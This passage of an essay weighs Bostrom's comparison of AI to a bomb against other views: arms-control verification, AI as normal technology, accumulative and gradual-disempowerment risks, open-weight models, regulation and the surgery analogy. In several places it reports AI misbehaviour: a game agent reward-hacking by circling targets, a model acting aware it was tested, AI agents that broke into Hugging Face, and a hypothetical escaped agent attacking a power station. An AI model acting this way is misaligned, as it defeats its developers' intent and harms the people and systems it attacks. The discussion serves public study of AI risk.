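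Verification is a further problem. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), inspectors have no similar way to check what an AI model can do, and have to be as capable as the developer to verify its abilities. For example, an inspector judging whether a model can find unknown flaws in banking software has to know how to look for such flaws. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of arms control appears in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that states could reduce the verification problem to a level they managed with nuclear weapons if they prepared early and concentrated on chips. His case is strongest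 for limits on the size of training runs and much weaker for limits on what finished models can do.

It is harder to know what to inspect with AI than with nuclear technology, because most uses of AI are ordinary commercial ones. A rule broad enough to cover every dangerous use would also cover many harmless businesses. Nuclear power, by contrast, supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its reactors are large and few. Even a crude nuclear weapon also changes a country's position in the world, whereas a crude AI model does not. The AI Frontiers commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage.

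Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies build most advanced AI and have good reasons to sell it widely. An agency of member states would have to inspect firms that guard their methods from one another. Trade secrets have already limited the access of outside evaluators invited by AI companies.

No event like the bombing of Hiroshima has yet made governments agree about the danger of AI. A Denver7 reporter asked Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at a university in Denver, whether people would need to see such a disaster before they acted. "Probably," he said, though he hoped it would not cost thousands or millions of lives.

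Supporters of an agency reply that these differences are matters of degree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to it. This is a fair answer to people who say governments would never accept intrusive inspections, but it does not explain how inspectors could recover a model that somebody has copied.

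### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds. She found that many writers use it to learn from failures, to borrow concepts or to make bold proposals respectable, and that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

The Baruch Plan, the failed American offer to put atomic energy under international control that Omar Bradley praised in 1948, is an example. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look equally unfair to its rivals. Amodei's plan to keep advanced chips from authoritarian states has this weakness, and the *Global Times* made a similar complaint about his call for a slowdown. Toby Ord drew a different lesson from the wartime bomb project. Soviet spies got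 its secrets despite extreme security, so he thinks a leading AI developer should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will leave time for it later.

"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal from 2025, borrows from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to reach superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to attack its AI infrastructure, which might deter it from trying. The proposal requires data centres to be vulnerable to attack, whether or not AI resembles a warhead.

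The economics commentator Martin Wolf defended the comparison more directly in June 2026. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, published in The Irish Times, he argues that it is not unreasonable, because AI might also bring great harms. He divides these into a collapse of human values, some huge specific dangers, such as attacks on computer systems and the design of lethal germs, and widespread disruption. He wants the United States and China to agree on something like a disarmament treaty, though he thinks attempts at regulation will probably fail.

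Wolf gives a good reason to take AI as seriously as nuclear weapons, but a danger that serious can still be several hazards rather than one. His own list supports the objection that AI is many hazards, as does his description of AI as the most "general" of general-purpose technologies. A treaty could limit the use of AI in designing germs, but it could do little about his worry that people will stop trying to understand things once machines do their thinking for them.

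Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks the comparison understates the danger. "We know how to control nuclear weapons," he told Fox News, as quoted by NDTV (2026). "We don't yet know how to control AI." His former colleague Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI more capable than people would obey its creators. He put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but called the risk from current models low.

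"Control" can mean making a device do as its owner wants, or it can mean limiting who owns one. Coxon's contrast is sound in the first sense, because a warhead does not choose its own target, but in the second sense it overstates how controllable nuclear weapons have been. Keeping them out of more hands has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, as when American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But enriched uranium is hard to make and cannot be copied, so governments had something to control. Coxon concludes that countries have no choice but to cooperate on AI, but his argument is about AI that surpasses people and does not apply to the rejected job applicant.

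### Normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

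Their main argument is that progress in AI methods is distinct from the spread of AI through the economy. A laboratory can produce a much better model overnight, but somebody then has to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric dynamos did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained a great deal only once they rebuilt their factories around the production line, rather than just swapping one source of power for another. This required a new layout and new ways of organising and training workers.

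Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They describe a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Hospitals that used it will be careful about adopting the next tool.

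On this account, a new model has little effect until people use it, and they adopt it slowly enough to notice and correct the harm, so there is no sudden event like a bomb's explosion. The two also deny that AI must become more powerful than people as it becomes more capable. They would limit what AI systems are allowed to do, through audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs, instead of trying to make an all-powerful system benevolent.

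For accidents, they think the right nuclear comparison is nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, because a country that ran its reactors carelessly would poison its own people first. Public fear then held the industry back in many countries. The comparison suggests ordinary safety regulation, and Hatz found a group of studies that recommend this for AI. One proposes that AI regulators, like nuclear regulators, require developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed threshold.

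In September 2025 the two published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which they warned that people who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their thesis. Their prediction was about what happens after a model's release, not the quality of any one model, so an impressive new model would not refute it either.

Two later developments challenge the thesis. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. The pair replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reporting that he found average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent, much as they would have expected. But they also say their argument from slow adoption does not cover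 misuse, because a criminal has no departments to reorganise and can use a new model on the day it appears. For misuse, they rely instead on defenders keeping up with attackers.

The other development is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that were still being tested and that no customer had adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, not its development, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. The damage was limited and people were able to investigate it, which fits the normal view better than the bomb analogy. But slow adoption does not protect against a system that causes harm before anyone adopts it.

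### Harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh accepts that AI could end civilization but doubts that it must do so all at once. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that the catastrophe would be one abrupt, large-scale event. Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems society depends on, until some event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

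Suppose fake videos make people distrust every news source, repeated cyberattacks make the electricity supply unreliable, and job losses strain public finances. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. For example, a government that people distrust will struggle to raise taxes for repairs. A disputed election or a severe winter might then bring down a society that could have coped with either before.

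Kasirzadeh compares this process to a frog in slowly heating water. The comparison is not quite right, because heat alone kills the frog, whereas the society she describes collapses only when a final shock follows the gradual damage. A house with rotten beams that falls in a storm would be a better comparison. An inspector who blamed only the storm would do nothing about rotting beams in other houses.

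A bomb contains all its destructive energy before anyone touches the trigger. Kasirzadeh denies that AI risk has to work this way. In her account, damage builds up over time, and the event that finally sets off a catastrophe may be minor and unrelated to AI. Preventing that event only delays the catastrophe until another one triggers it. On this view, it is better to repair the damage as it occurs, so the study of existential risk should include harms that many writers classify as merely social or ethical.

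The hypothesis describes how a catastrophe could happen but doesn't show how likely it is. Societies also recover from shocks, so the damage would have to build up faster than people could repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern with slow, spreading harms but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also worry less than she does about attackers and more about companies and governments that use AI to pursue their ordinary interests.

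### Disempowerment without an explosion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the world even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and AI systems never plot to take power.

They start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Workers can strike and customers can go elsewhere, and a government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep workers productive and reasonably content.

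If AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, these reasons weaken together. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to care what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to fear from its citizens. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

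In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces, even while measured growth is very strong. In the more severe one, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

Gradual disempowerment, unlike a bomb, has no trigger. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), gradual loss of control does not come from a single agent causing a single event, so much of it has to be managed later, as AI enters society. It also doesn't require anyone to act childishly. A manager who replaces her staff to save the firm may be wise, informed and sorry to do it. Bostrom's analogy still fits in only one way, which is that there are many children. Any firm or country that refuses to go along falls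 behind, so nobody can stop the process alone. In this respect, gradual disempowerment is a purer case of weak collective control than the bomb.

The argument depends on AI replacing almost all human work. If people remain necessary for some important tasks, they keep some of their bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this, because they think a growing share of jobs will consist of directing and checking AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that such gradual accounts also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress were interrupted, people would have more time to adapt. The slow scenario involves less dramatic events than the sudden one, but it is not a more cautious forecast, because it may require AI to become almost as capable.

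### One overriding hazard

Bostrom can answer the objection that AI is many hazards by pointing out that the bomb in his analogy stands only for superintelligence, not for other AI such as hiring programs. A technology can also have many hazards, one of which matters more than all the rest. Flour mills used to ruin workers' lungs over many years, and their machinery crushed hands, but the dust in the air could also explode and destroy the building with everyone in it. A miller who knew about all three dangers would still have been right to forbid open flames first.

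Critics of the nuclear comparison make an exception for superintelligence in both the AI Frontiers commentary and the essay on normal technology. In the latter, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their name for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, but they admit that such policies would be appealing and possibly necessary if future AI were a superintelligence. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about whether the overriding hazard exists.

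They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out an impact that year. The example supports research, but studying AI can be riskier than observing an asteroid, because one of the main ways to learn about more capable AI is to build it.

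The reply works better as a defence of Bostrom's passage than of the advice to put the bomb down. A miller can forbid flames and keep the mill running, but superintelligence, if it comes, will probably come from the same chips, methods and companies that produce useful AI, and nobody knows exactly where the dangerous part begins. Arms control has faced this problem before, and one study that Hatz reviews concludes from a Cold War missile treaty that inspectors need a technical way to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Until someone finds one for AI, a ban on superintelligence will also block some useful AI.

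People also cannot avoid the choice by guarding against every hazard, because some remedies conflict. If superintelligence is the main danger, having few developers under close government supervision helps, but if the main danger is that companies and governments will abuse AI, concentrating it in a few hands increases that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor see no way to remove this conflict, though they list measures that would help in either case, such as public reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks.

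### A cyberattack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. It uses AI to search the staff's social media profiles and write a convincing email to one employee, who gives away a password. The gang then uses AI to find a flaw in the hospital's software and takes over the network.

Someone who thinks of AI as a bomb will try to keep a dangerous model away from a gang, while someone who thinks of it as electricity will assume that the gang has a model and try to protect the hospital it might attack.

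| Step in the attack | Keep the model from the gang | Protect the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The gang obtains a model | License developers, ban the release of open weights, restrict chips | Give the hospital's defenders equally good models |
| It writes the email | Train the model to refuse | Filter incoming email and train staff |
| It uses the password | Close the gang's account with the AI company | Limit what each employee's account can reach |
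| It exploits the flaw | Remove the relevant skills from the model | Find and repair flaws first, and pay outsiders who report them |

Refusals work poorly against the email because nothing in it is obviously wrong. A model helping to write a persuasive message to a nurse cannot distinguish a conference organiser from a thief. An email filter can work the same way whether an AI or a person wrote the message. Removing a model's skill at finding flaws has a different drawback, since the hospital's own defenders need that skill to find the same flaws before the gang does.

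Kapoor and Narayanan support the second column partly with history. Security researchers have for years used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, and these find flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders had better access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a standard means of protection. They admit that such transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

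Kapoor and Narayanan also think restrictions on access can gain only a few months, because open-weight models are never far behind the best closed ones. Those months could still help the hospital. If defenders get a powerful model first and use the time to repair their software, the gang will find fewer flaws when it gets a similar model later. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing of new models could help in this way. But schools, hospitals and small government agencies often have no one to do the repairs, and without repairs a delay helps little. Industry efforts such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants help, but Kapoor and Narayanan call them insufficient.

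The case for protecting the hospital also assumes that some attacks will succeed and that people will recover from them. A hospital can go back to paper records for a week, restore its systems and learn from what happened. That assumption would hold for many cyberattacks, including some very costly ones. It would fail if an AI system could disable power, communications and hospitals everywhere at once and stop people from restoring them. Better email filters would help little against such an attack, and it would matter a great deal whether anyone had been able to build the system.

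## Who counts as the child, and who as the adult?

In Bostrom's analogy the children are all of humanity, and there is no adult. People who borrow the analogy often assign the roles differently. A minister who thinks of AI companies as the children will see the state as the adult and want to license the companies. A company that thinks of its customers as the children may see itself as the adult and want to restrict them. The minister and the company can therefore disagree about policy even if they agree on every fact about the technology.

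| Who plays the child | Who could play the adult | Policies that follow |
|---|---|---|
| All humanity | Nobody who exists yet | General restraint, better institutions |
| AI developers | Governments | Licences, inspections, liability for harm |
| Rival states | An international body | Treaties, with checks that each side keeps them |
| Ordinary users | Developers or regulators | Closed models, refusals, age checks |

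Casting all humanity as the child spreads responsibility too widely. Telling humanity to grow up makes the same demand of a bus driver who has never used a chatbot as of the head of an AI company, even though the driver controls no AI system and has no AI work to stop.

### Developers as children

In Bostrom's analogy, one of the children presses the button out of curiosity. Curiosity also motivates AI researchers, according to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing modern AI. He told Fortune that researchers work on problems that make them curious and do not start from a shared concern for the future of humanity, while company owners want short-term profits.

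Critics object that comparing developers to children excuses AI companies, which have an adult motive, profit. When a four-year-old fires a gun, people blame whoever left it within reach. If developers are children, most of the blame shifts to the governments that failed to stop them. But AI companies employ lawyers and safety researchers, publish assessments of the dangers of their own models, and then decide to go ahead. They are more like a mining company that knows its dust harms people and weighs that harm against the cost of ventilation. People call such a company negligent or greedy and sue it.

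The usual reply is that competent adults can still act recklessly as a group. Bostrom's paper on the urn of inventions gives the example of the wartime atomic bomb project, where many scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, then carried on after Germany's defeat. The states that later held the bomb did no better. At the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 nuclear warheads. Both sides accepted that the threat was real, and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. Most of the people involved in these events were well informed, and many were brilliant.

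This reply explains how adults can produce a childish result, but it does not excuse them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That excuse works only if the replacement is at least as careless. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, which gives a total risk of about 9.6%. If one leaves and nobody replaces it, the total falls to about 8.6%, so leaving removes nearly all of the risk that developer had added. In science a replacement often does arrive, because several groups are often working on the same problem, but even then the first group to succeed has made the danger arrive sooner.

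Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why private companies are allowed to build AI if it is as dangerous as its makers say, given that American law forbids them to build nuclear weapons. Amodei had recently compared exporting advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. His comparison describes a general-purpose technology well, but it leaves Thompson's question open, because no government would let the owner of a scooter factory that also made warheads decide which products to sell.

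### Users as children

Some users are literally children. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with parental controls and limits on romantic conversation. Users get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18, so an adult whom the software mistakes for a minor will get it too.

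For that adult, the restriction is paternalism, or restricting people for their own good. Stopping someone from buying a weapon that could kill strangers protects other people, so a person can oppose paternalism and still support that restriction. The dispute over open-weight models is mainly about danger to others.

Hinton has been comparing the release of such models to the spread of nuclear weapons since 2023. He first did so in an argument on X with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought people were exaggerating the risks of AI. Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too* takes its headline from Hinton's sarcastic reply.

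At a conference in Toronto in February 2024, Hinton said that releasing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a North American chain of electronics shops. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that he no longer thought it feasible to slow AI down, because there was too much financial pressure to go faster. Instead, he wanted regulators to keep large models closed.

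That August Hinton explained the economics to an audience in Las Vegas. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) notes that training a large model can cost more than $100 million. Few criminal gangs could spend that much, but once a company has released the trained parameters, a gang needs only to fine-tune them, which means training the model a little further for its own purposes. Hinton called releasing the parameters "crazy".

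Hinton's explanation suggests that a released model is more like enriched uranium than a finished bomb, because somebody else has already done the slow and expensive part but the buyer still has work to do. The buyer in his analogy is closer to the criminal with an axe in Einstein's letter than to a child. The analogy also assumes that the product could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon. The models that people could download in 2024 have caused nothing on that scale, so Hinton's remark makes more sense as a forecast about later models.

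LeCun supports open models because he expects people to get much of their information through AI systems, and thinks it would be dangerous for a handful of companies to own all of them. He and other supporters also argue that outside researchers can find faults in a model more easily if they can examine it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said in August 2026 that Amodei believed frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks himself thought it "too powerful to centralize".

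People have made this argument even about nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's writer, whom Bostrom quotes in a note, argued that secrecy gave a few designated experts the power to declare subjects off limits, and so helped the nuclear establishment carry on undisturbed. Publishing a design was less dangerous than it sounds, because a reader would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone who downloads an AI model faces a lower barrier, because he can rent the computers he needs to run it.

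The case that openness spreads power is also weaker because people still need computing power to train and run open models. Kahn reports that Amodei made this point in reply to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said that open models only partly address the concentration of power, and that he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models and dealt with the specific risks they bring.

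If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan think, a ban on releasing models openly would gain little more than those months. A ban in one country would also not bind developers elsewhere, and Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. The best argument for caution is that developers cannot take back a model once they have released it. Before releasing a model, a developer could test it for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a lethal germ, and keep it closed if it had them. That would treat users as adults in most matters, and the case for it would not depend on whether AI in general resembles a bomb.

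### Companies as the adults

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025, Clark (2025) told a story about a child who has no dangerous object. He recalled lying in bed as a boy and seeing shapes in the dark that he took for creatures. When he turned on the light, they were a pile of clothes on a chair, or a lampshade. Now, he said, humanity is the child and the planet is the bedroom, but the light shows "true creatures", the AI systems that people have built. He said that some people would prefer to believe these are only a pile of clothes, and that some are spending a great deal of money to persuade others of it.

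In the familiar version of this story, a parent comes in and says there is nothing to fear. In Clark's version, the people who say this are wrong and want to turn the light off again. Clark counts himself among the children and says he is frightened too. But because he has seen what is in the room and is telling the others about it, his role is close to the adult's.

As part of his evidence, Clark cites an AI agent that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The agent had learned to play a boat-racing game in which it earned points by hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, its boat circled in the middle of the course, crashing into walls and catching fire, because it could hit the same target again and again. Clark sees the same problem in today's language models, whose developers reward them for something that only roughly matches what people want. He also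 cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether such a system is conscious, only on the fact that something complicated is happening inside it that its makers can neither fully explain nor predict.

This evidence supports the claim that AI systems are unpredictable, but the word "creature" implies more than unpredictability. Wiener's enchanted broom would have behaved much like the boat without being a creature. Clark also says that anyone who thinks the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", but that follows only if he is right about the creature, which his opponents dispute.

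His recommendations are milder than the story. He wants AI companies to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and others. He tells people worried about jobs to force the companies to share economic data, and people worried about misaligned AI to force them to publish what they know about it. In these proposals the public is the adult, and Anthropic is one of the children it supervises. But he also says that a public crisis would give policymakers cover for more ambitious measures, and a suspicious listener could take that as a plan.

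Sacks, who was then still at the White House, replied to a post by Clark that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a leading company in it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks thought Anthropic was frightening people into accepting rules that it could afford to follow but start-ups could not. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made the same complaint in terms close to Bostrom's, doubting that Amodei was "AI's well-meaning adult".

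The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. The investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys", but Nolan (2025) points out in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that his firm had invested in it.

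Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, gave a more useful answer because he discussed a particular law. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He said he would prefer one national standard to a collection of state laws, but did not think anyone could wait for Congress.

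The exemption is good evidence against the charge that this law was a trap for start-ups, but it does not answer that charge for every rule Anthropic might support. A limit on open-weight models, for example, could help companies that sell access to closed ones, and an exemption based on revenue would not protect a large competitor that gives its models away. A rule is also not necessarily bad because a company would profit from it. Companies that make fire doors profit from fire regulations, but people in tall buildings still need fire doors. It is sensible to check who would pay for each rule and whether it would reduce the danger, using evidence from people who sell neither AI models nor shares in start-ups.

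### Is there an adult now?

Several institutions have a little of the wisdom and strength that Bostrom's adult would need.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But these powers depend mostly on a company wanting to sell in Europe, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested in America. Hinton complained in Las Vegas that the European rules also exempt military uses.

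In the United States, SB 53 requires developers to publish their precautions, which helps outsiders notice a careless developer but does not ensure that the precautions are good. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. A federal agency that tested and approved models would be closer to an adult. Sacks has mocked this idea as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that approval would be slow and that China would gain an advantage because it would not accept the same limits. Kahn replies that most people support licensing drivers, that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than America on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content. His examples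 show that an industry can survive regulation, but not that regulators could judge a frontier model as easily as a restaurant kitchen.

American and Chinese agencies cannot take a trigger away from each other's countries, and European agencies cannot take one from China. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree on a name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement of a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, which follows President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese announcement of an "AI Dialogue".

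On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions about the differences" between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

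Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told other Pacific leaders the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The Straits Times found no major breakthrough in the talks.

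A way to report incidents is still worth having. If an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power station, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But in the analogy's terms, a reporting system is an arrangement between two children who each keep a trigger. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked the same way, and their arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years.

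### The price of a stronger adult

An institution that could take away every trigger would be more powerful than any government in history. In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considered what it would need to do by ruling out other measures. Censorship fails because other people rediscover a dangerous idea. Restricting materials fails if they are as common as glass and batteries. Punishment does not deter a person who is willing to die, and one developer's caution achieves little if careless ones follow.

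Bostrom is left with two remedies. One is preventive policing, the ability to stop any person or small group before they commit a catastrophic crime. The other is global governance, the ability to make states cooperate even when their security is at stake. Some technologies would require both, because perfect policing at home would not stop a government from striking first at a rival, and a treaty between governments would not stop a lone killer they had all failed to notice. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens out of respect for their privacy would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

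He calls his version of thorough policing the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom also imagines that states without such a system might imprison people in advance. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. Even that ratio would be hard to reach. Suppose again that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is a plotter. A test that caught every plotter and wrongly accused only one innocent person in a thousand would send eight million innocent people to prison, a thousand for each plotter.

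He acknowledges that surveillance could protect a tyrant from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority punish anyone who lived differently. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, there might be no other country left to show that people could live better. Because a new threat might leave only days to respond, governments would have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

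Bostrom suggests designing the system so that it works only with the consent of several independent bodies and shows each official only the information he needs. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He says that he offers no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Requiring consent from several bodies has the same drawback as requiring unanimity among five developers, because any one body could block a rescue as well as an abuse.

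Calling a world government the "adult" makes this bargain look better than it is. Most parents love their children, and their authority ends when the children grow up, but nothing would guarantee that a world government cared about the people it ruled or ever gave up its power. Giving every trigger to one holder reduces the danger only if that holder is safer than all the others combined, and citizens would need some way to remove it if it turned out not to be.

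Frontier AI does not yet require universal surveillance, because the data centres that train the most capable models are few and hard to hide. Inspectors could monitor those buildings without making anyone wear a camera, although checking what happens inside them is difficult, and the inspectors' own power would still need limits. Universal surveillance becomes tempting only if a model that can cause mass destruction runs on equipment that ordinary people can own or rent. People who defend open-weight models because they fear concentrated power therefore have their own reason to want dangerous models withheld. If someone used a freely available model to destroy a city, frightened voters might demand the surveillance that these people most want to avoid.

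## Is building AI more like risky surgery than like playing with a bomb?

Twelve years after writing the bomb passage, Bostrom (2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Without treatment, the patient can expect to live several more months. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it adds up. A bypass operation carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health.

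Bostrom offered the surgery comparison in place of Russian roulette, in which a player fires a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at his own head. He cites a 2023 article by Hunt and Yampolskiy, whose title calls building superintelligence riskier than the game, and 2024 remarks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A roulette player has about a 17% chance of dying, and he stays healthy if he refuses to play. A heart patient with months to live might sensibly accept the same risk from surgery, because refusing it would not save her.

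Bostrom objects that the roulette comparison treats not building superintelligence as safe. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases he thinks a superintelligence could cure. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on building it. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

| | Children with a bomb (2014) | Heart patient (2026) |
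|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | All humanity | People alive today |
| What happens if nobody acts | Nothing, as long as nobody presses a trigger | The illness kills the patient |
| What acting can bring | The blast | Death in surgery, or many healthy years |
| What there is to choose | Whether to put the bomb down | Whether to operate, and when |
| What waiting can bring | No help, since there is no adult | Perhaps a more skilful surgeon |
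| Who can act | Any one of many children | One patient, with a surgeon |

The surgery analogy adds an illness, a benefit and a choice of when to operate. It leaves out the crowd of children, so it no longer describes a danger that any one of several parties could set off.

### Now or never

The paper's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

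Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

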